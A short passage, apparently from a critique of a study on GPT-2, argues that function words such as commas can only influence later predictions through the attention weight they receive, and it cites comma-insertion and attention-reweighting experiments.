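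They also found that inserting commas between neighbouring content words, a rough stand-in for clause boundaries, harmed predictions less than inserting random words at random places. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the right word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. They infer that function words help through the information in their vectors and not through the attention they receive. These can't be alternatives, because attention is the only step in these models that moves information between positions, so a comma's vector can affect a later word only if some head gives it weight. The experiment with $\delta$ shows no general benefit from giving function words more weight than the trained model does, but the model may still need the weight they already have.
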